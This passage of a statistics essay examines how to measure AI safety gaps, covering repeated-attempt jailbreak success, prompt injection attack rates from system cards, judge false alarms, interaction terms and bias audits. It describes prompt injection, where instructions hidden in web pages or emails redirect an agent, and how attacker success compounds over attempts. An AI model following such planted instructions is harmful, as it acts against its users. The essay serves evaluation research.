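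Multiplying the two rates also assumes that whether a model complies with a question doesn't depend on whether it knows the answer. If a model complies with half of the dangerous questions and knows the answers to half, the product is 25%. The true share that get a correct, compliant answer could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how often the model complies with the questions it can answer. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their score is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test. If this shortfall varied with model size, the trend in the safety gap would be wrong too.

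### At least one success in many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

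A small chance of success per attempt, p, can add up quickly over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts.

Now suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time against group A and 2% of the time against group B. These probabilities never change.

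| Attempts | Group A | Group B | Difference | Unsafe ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 9 points | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24 points | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 23 points | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 99.8% | 5 points | 1.05 | 22 |

The difference grows to a maximum of 25 points at 69 attempts, then shrinks as both groups approach 100%. A researcher would report a widening gap when comparing 1 attempt with 50, but a narrowing one when comparing 50 with 300. The ratio of the unsafe rates falls throughout. The odds ratio keeps rising, so switching to log-odds doesn't remove the widening here.

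### A scale that cancels out repetition

The complementary log-log scale is designed for this kind of problem. It replaces a rate P with

log(−log(1 − P)).

To see why it works, write P for the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Then

1 − P = (1 − p)ᵏ.

Taking the logarithm of both sides and changing the sign gives

−log(1 − P) = k × [−log(1 − p)].

Taking the logarithm again gives

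log(−log(1 − P)) = log k + log(−log(1 − p)).

Making k attempts instead of one adds log k to every group's value, so the gap between groups stays the same. In the example, group A starts at −4.60 and group B at −3.90. Fifty attempts add 3.91 to both, which gives −0.69 and 0.01. The gap is 0.70 both before and after, and it would still be 0.70 after 300 attempts.

This number is easier to interpret if we undo the outer logarithm. The constant *e* to the power of 0.70 is about 2, which means that an attacker needs about twice as many attempts against group A to have the same chance of success as against group B. For example, 50 attempts against group B succeed 63.6% of the time, and 100 attempts against group A succeed 63.4% of the time. We can call this the attempt ratio, and calculate it directly from the two groups' rates:

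attempt ratio = log(1 − B) / log(1 − A).

When both rates are low, the attempt ratio is almost the same as the unsafe ratio. They come apart as the rates rise.

Unlike log-odds, the complementary log-log scale treats safe and unsafe responses differently, so swapping the two labels would change the size of the gap. This asymmetry makes sense for repeated attacks, because an attacker needs only one success while the system has to resist every attempt.

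### Attack rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes the chance that a prompt injection attack succeeds within 1 attempt and within 15 attempts. In this type of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The security company Gray Swan runs the benchmark, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July 2026 card. Anthropic's September card used a revised version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

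The last column of this table shows what the formula predicts for 15 attempts from the rate for one.

| Card | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
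| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 grew from 0.3 percentage points with one attempt to 3.5 within 15, while the attempt ratio went from 2.5 to 2.8. The one-attempt rates, 0.5% and 0.2%, are rounded to the nearest 0.1%, so the first ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7. So these rates aren't evidence that Opus 5's advantage per attempt grows when the attacker keeps trying, and repetition is enough to explain the wider gap in percentage points.

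The same is true of the widening gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from the first section. The attempt ratio was 6.0 with one attempt, 7.2 within ten and 6.7 within 15. But the single-attempt rate of 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is rounded. Anthropic also reports that five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, which is 0.07%. With that figure, the formula predicts 1.0% within 15 attempts, as observed, and the attempt ratio for a single attempt becomes 8.6. So whether the attempt ratio rose or fell depends on rounding. Even 0.07% is uncertain, because with only five successes the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high.

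Rates from the two cards aren't directly comparable. An attacker's chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September card. Between the two, the scenarios and attacks changed, and Anthropic began testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, as they do in its products. Comparing Opus 4.8's July result with Fable 5.1's September result would count these changes as part of the gap between the models.

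Anthropic writes that an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. This is correct for 15 attempts, but for a single attempt the ratio is about 15. (The comparison may also be uneven because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.) From one attempt to 15, the difference between Sol and Opus 5 grew from 2.9 to 18 percentage points, while the attempt ratio fell from about 16 to 11. This time rounding can't explain the change, since the first ratio must be at least 12. Something is wrong with the formula itself, which predicted a success rate of 37.6% against Sol after 15 attempts, but the actual rate was 20.0%.

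### Some prompts are harder than others

The formula assumes that every prompt or scenario is equally easy to attack. In a real test, the attacker succeeds on the easy ones in the first few attempts and spends the rest on the hard ones. The average success rate therefore rises more slowly than the formula predicts, which is why all six predictions in the table are too high.

This can even reverse the order of two groups. Suppose group A still has a 1% chance on every prompt and group B still averages 2%, but group B now has a 20% chance on a tenth of the prompts and no chance on the others.

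| Attempts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 10.0% |

Group B is less safe than group A with one attempt and much safer with 50. No change of scale can remove this crossover. Yet the chance of success per attempt never changed on any prompt, and the formula is correct for each prompt separately. The crossover occurs because the risk is spread differently in the two groups, not because repeated attempts weakened group A's safeguards.

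Anthropic's July card has a real example that is almost as extreme. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a computer's screen, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, we would expect about nine of them to have at least one success. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

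Differences in difficulty between scenarios can badly distort a comparison. In the coding tests from the first section, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 scenarios. The attempt ratio is 13 for a single attempt but only 2.2 for 200 attempts, while the gap in success rates grew from 6.5 to 25 percentage points. The formula predicts at least one success against Opus 4.8 in all 40 scenarios, so the 17 without one must have been far harder than average.

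The problem gets worse with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. If that figure is for 100 attempts, the gap is 29 points and the attempt ratio is about 2.5, whereas a reader relying on the formula would have expected almost no gap.

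### What the average does instead

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain what shape the average curve takes. They reanalysed data from two earlier studies, in which language models made repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and attackers made repeated attempts at getting models to answer 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the success rate followed the formula. (This is less of a test than it sounds, because the usual way of estimating the success rate for k attempts starts from the share of all attempts that succeeded, and so has independence built in.)

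The average over all prompts behaved differently. For most models, it approximately followed a power law:

−log(average success rate) = a × k⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. The left-hand side is close to the share of prompts that the attacker still hasn't broken, once that share is small. On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt. Under a power law, the unbroken share shrinks by a constant factor only each time the number of attempts doubles, which is much slower.

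For example, suppose the prompts' success rates for a single attempt, p, are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all values of p, which is 1 / (k + 1), so a tenth are unbroken after nine attempts. If every prompt had the average success rate of 50%, only 0.2% would be. Prompts with very low success rates account for nearly all of the difference.

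Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears if and only if the test contains enough prompts with success rates close to zero, distributed in a particular way. The more such prompts there are, the smaller b is and the more slowly the average rises. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack success rate rose faster than a power law because attackers eventually succeeded on every prompt, leaving no group of very hard prompts to slow the average.

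When the average follows a power law, the complementary log-log scale no longer cancels out repetition. Taking logarithms of the equation gives

log(−log(average success rate)) = log a − b log k.

So the scale that fits is log(−log P), which uses P where the complementary version uses 1 − P. Even on this scale, the gap between two models stays constant only if they have the same b. If one model has a larger share of very hard prompts, the gap changes with the number of attempts on both scales.

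A safer approach is to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results. This requires the success rate on each prompt, which system cards generally don't give, and many attempts per prompt, because a prompt with a 0.1% chance of success will usually have no successes in 100 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve to the whole distribution of single-attempt rates, including the share of prompts that nobody has broken yet. On simulated data, their method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of the standard method, which fits a line to the averages.

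### Learning attackers and accumulating false alarms

Unequal difficulty makes the average rise more slowly than the formula predicts, but an attacker who learns from each failure can make it rise faster. The attempts then aren't independent, and p increases as the attack continues. Nguyen and colleagues note that their 60% example doesn't necessarily describe such attacks. If a gap widens on the complementary log-log scale when the attacker adapts, the attacker may be learning more from one system's refusals than from the other's. That would be a real effect of the stressor, which the researcher would have to separate from the effect of unequal difficulty.

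The two groups also need to face the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared attack methods on the Vicuna model. One method led another by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request and the other could collect only one. When both were limited to five responses, the first method trailed by 50 points. They note that they had also changed how the first method searched, so the number of responses may not be the only cause.

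Repeated attempts also compound the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses in one language and 2% in another, a perfectly safe system will produce the rates shown for groups A and B in the earlier table. The false gap grows from 1 percentage point to 24 over 50 attempts. On the complementary log-log scale the gap stays constant, but it still comes entirely from the judge's errors.

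Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, each 100 times with the same wording. In their main test without any attack, neither a search for refusal phrases nor an AI judge had found any success against this model. After 100 responses per request, the phrase search counted a success for all 50 requests and the AI judge for 25. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the phrase search counts those as successes. The AI judge's 50% is more believable, but it could also include false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged just 0.7% of safe responses would reach 50% after 100 responses per request, even if the model never gave an unsafe one.

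## Testing whether a gap has widened

Most of the calculations so far treated the rates as exact. In a real study they are estimates from a limited number of prompts, so a gap can seem to widen by chance. To check this, researchers assume that the gap didn't change, which is the null hypothesis, and work out how surprising their data would be if that were true. But "the gap didn't change" is a different hypothesis on each scale, so two researchers who use different scales can run correct tests on the same data and get different answers.

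### Interactions in linear and logistic models

A regression model predicts an outcome by adding up terms. With two groups and two conditions, the sum is

c + (g if the group is B) + (s if there is stress) + (i if both apply),

where i is the interaction. In a linear model, this sum is the unsafe-response rate. In a logistic model, it is the log-odds of an unsafe response.

In the fictional example, stress raises group A's rate from 10% to 40% and group B's from 20% to 60%. The two models describe these rates as follows.

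| Term | Linear model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| c (group A without stress) | 10% | −2.20 |
| g (group B) | +10 points | +0.81 |
| s (stress) | +30 points | +1.79 |
| i (interaction) | +10 points | 0 |

Without an interaction term, the linear model predicts 10 + 10 + 30 = 50% for group B under stress, so it needs an interaction term of 10 points to reach 60%. The logistic model reaches 60% without one, because −2.20 + 0.81 + 1.79 is about 0.4, the log-odds of 60%.

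Both models fit the four rates exactly because each has four parameters. The data therefore can't show which model is right.

### Coefficients and probabilities

A common mistake is to fit a logistic regression and then describe its interaction coefficient as a change in probability. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the coefficient can have the opposite sign from the interaction in probabilities, and that standard software didn't test the latter.

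Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the formula for two yes-or-no variables. Write F for the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Then

interaction in probabilities = F(c + g + s + i) − F(c + s) − F(c + g) + F(c).

This is the difference-in-differences. In the fictional example, i is zero, but the formula gives 60 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 10 percentage points.

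*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) gives an example in which the interaction coefficient and the change in the percentage-point gap have opposite signs. If we treat the example's outcomes as unsafe-response rates, stress raises group A's rate from 73.1% to 88.1% and group B's from 90.5% to 97.1%. The interaction coefficient is +0.25, and the odds ratio between the groups rises from 3.5 to 4.5. But the difference between their rates shrinks from 17 percentage points to 9, because group B has little room left to get worse.

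Researchers often raise *e* to the power of the interaction coefficient and call the result an odds ratio. Norton and colleagues point out that it is a ratio of two odds ratios, here 4.5 / 3.5 = 1.28, so it doesn't mean that anything became 28% more likely.

Ai and Norton reviewed 72 articles from 13 economics journals that used interactions in nonlinear models, and concluded that none had interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly. In *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, Mize (2019) checked 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* and found that 50 had relied only on the coefficient to decide whether an interaction was significant. The journal's editors have since told authors to stop doing this.

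These criticisms assume that the researcher wants to know about probabilities, and Mize states this assumption openly. Simonsohn argues that it doesn't always hold, and distinguishes mechanical interactions from conceptual ones. For example, someone who already loves a house will probably buy it, so a better price hardly changes the probability. This interaction is mechanical because it comes from the curve flattening near 100%. It would be conceptual if loving the house made the person care less about the price. Simonsohn recommends looking at probabilities to predict what will happen, and at the coefficient to find out whether one factor changes the influence of another.

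The coefficient separates the two kinds of interaction only if the logistic curve is correct. If the true curve has another shape, the coefficient includes part of the mechanical interaction. Rohrer and Arslan say that psychologists interpret the coefficient out of habit rather than on principle, and they make a similar complaint about the preference for probabilities in economics and sociology.

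A further problem is that the interaction in probabilities differs from prompt to prompt when a model includes other variables, such as the prompt's topic or length. Ai and Norton calculate the interaction for each prompt and average the results. Greene (2010) doubts that tests of such effects are necessarily informative, and suggests ways to examine them without a test. The average can also mislead, as Simonsohn shows with an example where the interaction is +11 points in one place and −8 in another. The average of +1.5 points describes neither.

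### False findings that grow with the sample

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated what happens when the statistical model doesn't match the outcome. They generated yes-or-no data from a logistic model with two predictors and no interaction, then analysed it with both a linear and a logistic model. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting, with samples of 250 to 1,000.

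A test at the usual 5% level should find an interaction in about 5% of such datasets. Logistic regression did, and so did the linear model when about half the answers were "yes". When about 88% were "yes", the linear model found interactions far too often, and larger samples made this worse.

The reason lies in the shape of the logistic curve. Write u = b₀ + b₁x + b₂z for the log-odds, where x and z are the two predictors. Near u = 0, the probability is approximately

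1/2 + u/4 − u³/48.

Multiplying out u³ produces the term 6b₀b₁b₂xz, and dividing by −48 turns it into

−(1/8) × b₀b₁b₂ × xz.

So the product xz appears in the probability even though the log-odds have no such term. A linear model with an interaction term will detect it. The xz term vanishes if b₀ is zero, which corresponds to a rate of 50%.

When fewer than half of responses are unsafe, b₀ is negative. If x and z both make unsafe responses more likely, the term is then positive, and the two predictors seem to reinforce each other. A linear analysis of fairly rare unsafe responses will therefore tend to show a widening gap even if the stressor adds the same amount to every group's log-odds.

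If the four rates in the fictional example were the true ones, a test of the difference-in-differences would be significant in about 13% of studies with 50 prompts per cell (one group under one condition), 38% of studies with 200 and 96% of studies with 1,000. A test of the logistic interaction would be significant in about 5% of studies at all three sample sizes.

Whether these findings would be false depends on whether the claim is about log-odds or rates. Domingue and colleagues count them as false because they generated their data without an interaction in log-odds. But the 10 extra points in the fictional example are real as a difference between rates, and a linear model with two groups and two conditions estimates them correctly.

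Domingue and colleagues also give a real example, a genetic study of whether the link between people's genes and major depression was stronger among those who had experienced trauma. The interaction was significant in a linear model but not in a logistic one. On a graph of probabilities, the line for people with trauma was much steeper than the line for people without it, but on a graph of log-odds the two lines were parallel.

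Robust standard errors, a common remedy when a model's assumptions fail, don't help here because they change the estimated uncertainty, while the problem is in the estimate itself. Domingue and colleagues found similar errors with counts, scores that have a floor, and scales that stretch out high values. A suitable model brought the error rate back to 5% for counts and floors. Stretched scales had no such fix, because researchers usually don't know how the scale is stretched.

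### Four intervals from the same rates

Suppose that each of the four fictional rates comes from 200 prompts, and that all 800 prompts are different and independent. The variance of a rate p from n prompts is p(1 − p)/n. For independent rates, the variance of the difference-in-differences is the sum of the four variances:

(0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 200 = 0.00365.

The square root, or standard error, is 6.0 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 11.8 points on either side of the estimate.

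For ratios, we calculate with logarithms and convert the results back. The variance is (1 − p)/(np) for the logarithm of an unsafe rate, p/(n(1 − p)) for the logarithm of a safe rate, and 1/(np(1 − p)) for log-odds. Each ratio in this table is the gap with stress divided by the gap without it, so 1 means no change.

| Change in the gap | Estimate | 95% interval | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 10 points | −2 to 22 points | 0 |
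| Ratio of odds ratios | 1.0 | 0.50 to 2.02 | 1 |
| Ratio of unsafe ratios | 0.75 | 0.44 to 1.29 | 1 |
| Ratio of safe ratios | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.94 | 1 |

Only the interval for safe ratios excludes the value for no change. A researcher who tried all four measures could report only the safe ratios and write that the gap widened significantly, while another could report only the odds ratios and write that there was no evidence of a change. Both statements would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would not know about the other. Choosing the main scale before seeing the results prevents this selective reporting.

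A larger study wouldn't make the measures agree. With 1,000 prompts per cell and the same rates, the difference-in-differences would show a significant widening of the gap (interval 5 to 15 points), while the ratio of unsafe ratios would show a significant narrowing (interval 0.59 to 0.95).

Rohrer and Arslan's mentoring data show such a conflict too. In percentage points, mentoring reduces quitting more among on-site staff, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 15.2 for the difference. The logistic interaction favours remote staff, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 1.81. Both intervals exclude zero, which makes chance a less likely explanation for each result but gives no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

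### Using the same prompts in every condition

Safety researchers often reuse prompts across conditions. They might translate 200 requests into a second language and run both versions with and without a long document before the request. The four unsafe-response rates are then not independent, because a request that gets an unsafe response in one condition is more likely to get one in the others.

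Mize gives a formula for testing whether two effects are equal that allows for this. Applied to the effects of stress on the two groups, it is

z = (effect on B − effect on A) / √(variance of effect on B + variance of effect on A − 2 × covariance).

The covariance measures how much the two estimated effects vary together. It is zero if the groups get different prompts. A z beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

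As an extreme case, suppose the 200 prompts have the same order of strength in every cell, so any prompt that gets an unsafe response in one cell also gets one in every cell with a higher rate. Stress then turns 60 responses unsafe in group A and 80 in group B, and 40 of these come from the same prompts. That leaves 20 prompts that change only in group A and 40 that change only in group B, so the difference-in-differences is (40 − 20) / 200 = 10 points, as before. But the variance is now

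0.00120 + 0.00105 − 2 × 0.00040 = 0.00145,

and the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points instead of from −2 to 22. The same four percentages now show a significant widening. On the odds scale the interval shrinks too, to between 0.66 and 1.52, but the estimate is still exactly 1.

Real prompts will rarely line up this neatly, so the interval would usually lie between these two. Calculating it requires the result for each prompt in each cell, not just the four rates.

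Repeating prompts within a cell gives a wider interval than running the same number of different prompts. If each cell has 20 prompts run ten times each, and the correlation between two runs of a prompt is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for 200 independent prompts. The interval for the difference-in-differences then runs from about −18 to 38 points.

A form of bootstrapping works in both situations and for any of the four measures. The researcher draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the gap varies, although 20 prompts would be too few to trust the estimate much.

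### A null hypothesis that removes too much

Even with a fixed scale, a test can go wrong if its null hypothesis rules out other effects along with the interaction. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) found this problem in audits of bias against people with several identities, such as Muslim women. These audits are meant to find combinations of identities that a model treats differently than the separate identities would predict.

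Many audits flag a combination of identities if it fares worse than each identity alone, but two separate effects can produce this result just by adding up. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher than a Hindu man on one scale and 4 points higher on the other. The distance between them across both scales is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which is more than either effect alone, so the audit flags the combination even though the effects don't interact.

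A safety study could make the same mistake. If switching to Hindi adds 5 points to the unsafe-response rate and a long input adds 10, both together add 15 points if the two don't interact. An increase larger than either one alone therefore doesn't show that the language gap widened.

A significance test may not catch the error. A common test shuffles the identity labels among the people in the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a result as large as the real one. But shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction, so the real data look unusual if identity matters at all, even without an interaction.

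Rahul and colleagues therefore build a null hypothesis that keeps the separate effects. They fit a model that only adds these effects together, subtract its prediction from each person's actual score, and flip the signs of the differences at random. An interaction pushes the differences for a combination in one direction, so the flips cancel it, while the separate effects stay in the predictions.

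They also replaced the measure with the distance between a combination's average score and the sum of the separate effects. To compare the methods, they made 150 synthetic datasets with separate effects but no interactions, each with 738 combinations to test. They then added interactions of known size to see how many each method would recover.

| What the test measures | What the null hypothesis removes | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
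|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over each identity alone | All effects of identity | 66.1 | 47.9% |
| Excess over each identity alone | Interactions only | 0.03 | 32.4% |
| Distance from the sum of effects | Interactions only | 0.09 | 84.4% |

The drop from 66.1 false flags to 0.09 reflects both changes. Changing only the null hypothesis removed nearly all the false flags, but the old measure then missed two thirds of the real interactions. That measure compares distances from the average person, so it often misses an interaction that changes the direction of a combination's scores more than their distance.

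The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates how well the test performs, because Rahul and colleagues planted a pattern that the same test had found in real data. When they instead put the whole interaction into a single question, the test detected 53% of the planted interactions. Separate regressions on each question detected 97%, but about half of their flags were false.

### Interactions that survived in 13 models

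Rahul and colleagues then applied their test to real models. They described 10,000 fictional Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Thirteen open models answered 82 questions about each person's personality, anxiety and depression.

The new test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combinations per model, or 3.0%. The old measure with shuffled labels flagged 52, and only about nine combinations were on both lists. If the new test is right, the old measure mostly flagged the wrong combinations.

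Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most strongly in all 13 models. The combinations "transgender and queer" and "transgender and heterosexual" were significant in every model, and "man and queer" was significant in 12.

To confirm this, Rahul and colleagues made four versions of the same description, changing only two labels. This is equivalent to using the same prompts in every cell, and it gives a separate difference-in-differences for each fictional person. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in all 13 models. The interaction was about five times as large as in a comparison between neighbouring levels of age and class, where they expected little interaction.

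The same method found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main test missed it because many combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 people, which was too few to test.

The direction of the interactions was less reliable than their existence. With the original wording, 10 of the 13 models gave queer transgender people lower anxiety scores than the separate effects predicted. With two other wordings, 5 of 12 and 1 of 12 did. The effect was also small, about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 21 in a typical model. When Rahul and colleagues tested five of the models on 5,000 new descriptions, about half of the flagged combinations were significant again. The smaller sample probably explains some of the failures, but a single flagged combination is still only tentative evidence of an interaction.

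### Rounding can create an interaction

The models in this audit had to answer in whole numbers, from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 3. Like the cut-offs in safety scores, rounding can create an interaction by itself. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, a person's hidden score is 2.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Two identities each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The recorded answer rises by a whole point when both identities are present and doesn't change when only one is, even though the hidden effects simply add up.

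In a large sample, random variation smooths out much of this. When Rahul and colleagues rounded synthetic data that had no planted interactions, almost every combination departed slightly from the sum of its separate effects, but on average only about 3 of the 738 departed enough for their test to be likely to detect them. Those few were enough for the test to flag at least one combination in 40% of the rounded datasets, rather than the 5% they had designed it for.

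Their main figure, 20%, excludes flags on combinations where they expected rounding to create a detectable interaction. In their preregistration, the plan they published in advance, they said they would count every flag in such data as false, so they also report the figure with those flags included. The other published methods did much worse, with false flags in at least 73% of datasets even by the more lenient count.

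To find out whether the test or the rounding was responsible, they kept the random variation of the rounded answers but adjusted the averages so that the effects added up exactly. The test then flagged between 3.0% and 6.5% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. So the interactions it had detected earlier existed in the rounded answers but not in the hidden scores.

This could have undermined the findings about gender identity and sexual orientation, so Rahul and colleagues also used ordinal models, which treat the answers as ordered categories and don't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. The interactions kept the same direction. Safety researchers who have a judge rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and then compare average ratings could run the same check.

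### Averaging over prompts changes odds ratios

Odds ratios have another property that can be mistaken for an interaction. Suppose half the prompts in a test are easy to handle safely, half are hard, and both groups get the same mix.

| Unsafe-response rate | Group A | Group B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| Hard prompts | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9.0 |
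| All prompts | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 for both easy and hard prompts, but only 5.4 for all of them together, even though both groups got the same prompts. This happens because averaging moves both groups' rates towards the middle, where a given difference corresponds to a smaller odds ratio. Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. The other measures don't have it. The difference stays at 40 points, and the unsafe ratio for all prompts is 2.3, between 5.0 for the easy ones and 1.8 for the hard ones.

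Now suppose a stressor multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 9 for every prompt in both groups.

| Unsafe-response rate with stress | Group A | Group B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 50% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Hard prompts | 90% | 98.8% | 9.0 |
| All prompts | 70% | 94.4% | 7.2 |

The odds ratio for all prompts combined rises from 5.4 to 7.2, although it stays at 9 for easy prompts and at 9 for hard prompts. With enough data, a logistic regression on the totals would show a significant interaction. Adding a term for prompt difficulty would remove it.

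So two researchers who both use log-odds can still disagree about whether a gap widened if only one of them accounts for prompt difficulty. The odds ratio of 9 compares the groups on prompts of the same difficulty, which is the relevant comparison for a claim about resistance. The odds ratios of 5.4 and 7.2 describe the average rates on this mix of prompts, and would change with a different mix even if both groups' safeguards stayed the same.

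## Which scale should count

A statistical test can show that a gap changed on one scale, but not which scale should count. Researchers have defended at least four answers. Some use differences because differences reflect how many people are harmed. Some prefer ratios because they see fairness as proportional. Others want the scale on which the underlying causes add up. The most cautious accept only conclusions about order, which hold on every scale.

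These answers lead to different conclusions about the fictional example, in which stress raises group A's unsafe-response rate from 10% to 40% and group B's from 20% to 60%.

### Counting the people harmed

Epidemiologists argued about which scale should count in the 1970s, and in 1980 Rothman, Greenland and Walker separated interaction in a statistical model from interaction that matters for public health. Looking back on the debate, Pearce and Greenland (2022) describe the view that a health authority should compare differences between risks, insofar as the consequences of its decision depend on the number of cases it causes or prevents.

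They illustrate this with hypothetical ten-year risks of lung cancer:

| Cases per 1,000 people | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 5 |
| Smokers | 10 | 35 |

Suppose a health service can help 1,000 smokers to quit, and quitting removes all the extra risk from smoking. The service would prevent 30 cases if the smokers were asbestos workers and 9 if they were not. A ratio makes smoking look less dangerous for asbestos workers, because smoking multiplies their risk by only seven and other people's by ten.

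By the same reasoning, the safety gap widened in the fictional example. For every 1,000 prompts from each group, group B gets 100 more unsafe responses than group A without stress and 200 more with it. The gap grows by 100 unsafe responses under stress, even though the odds ratio is 2.25 in both conditions.

Berrington de González and Cox also think differences may be preferable for public health and discuss a study of asbestos and smoking. Compared with people who had neither exposure, the risk of lung cancer was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times as high for people with both. If the effects added up, the last figure would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. The excess over 30.9 was not statistically significant, so Berrington de González and Cox conclude that asbestos workers don't need a special programme to stop smoking.

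This conclusion seems too strong. By these estimates, smoking added 32.9 times the baseline risk among people exposed to asbestos, over 50% more than the 20.7 times it added among others. The 95% interval for people with both exposures ran from 20.1 to 88.6, so the data are consistent with an additive effect but also with a much larger one.

Using differences assumes that harm depends on the number of cases, but it is a mistake to count cases equally if unsafe responses in one group do more damage. A difference also depends on today's starting rates, which was the problem with mentoring on-site staff just before the end of a pandemic. For decisions about harm, I think these are reasons to weight cases by severity and forecast the rates, not to use a ratio. Those adjustments don't help someone who wants to know how the stressor affects a system's safeguards.

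### Fairness as proportion

The argument for ratios is that no group should bear more than its share of a risk, whether the risk is large or small. On this view, the inequality is the same whether groups B and A get unsafe responses 2% and 1% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes the property behind this view, which is that doubling everyone's risk changes a measure based on differences but not one based on ratios.

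On this view, stress made the fictional system fairer, because the unsafe ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.5. That is hard to accept, since stress caused 400 more unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts in group B and only 300 more in group A. A defender can reply that a ratio measures only fairness, and that a change can make a system both fairer and worse for everyone.

This reply doesn't account for there being two ratios, one for unsafe responses and one for safe responses. Group B's share of safe responses fell from 89% of group A's to 67%, so by the second ratio stress made the system less fair. The paper on environmental justice advises decision-makers to define the outcome the same way each time. This makes their comparisons consistent, but they still have to decide whether to judge fairness by how often each group suffers harm or how often it avoids harm. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality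 Measurements* treats this choice as a value judgement, in addition to the choice between differences and ratios.

### Health inequalities that rise and fall at once

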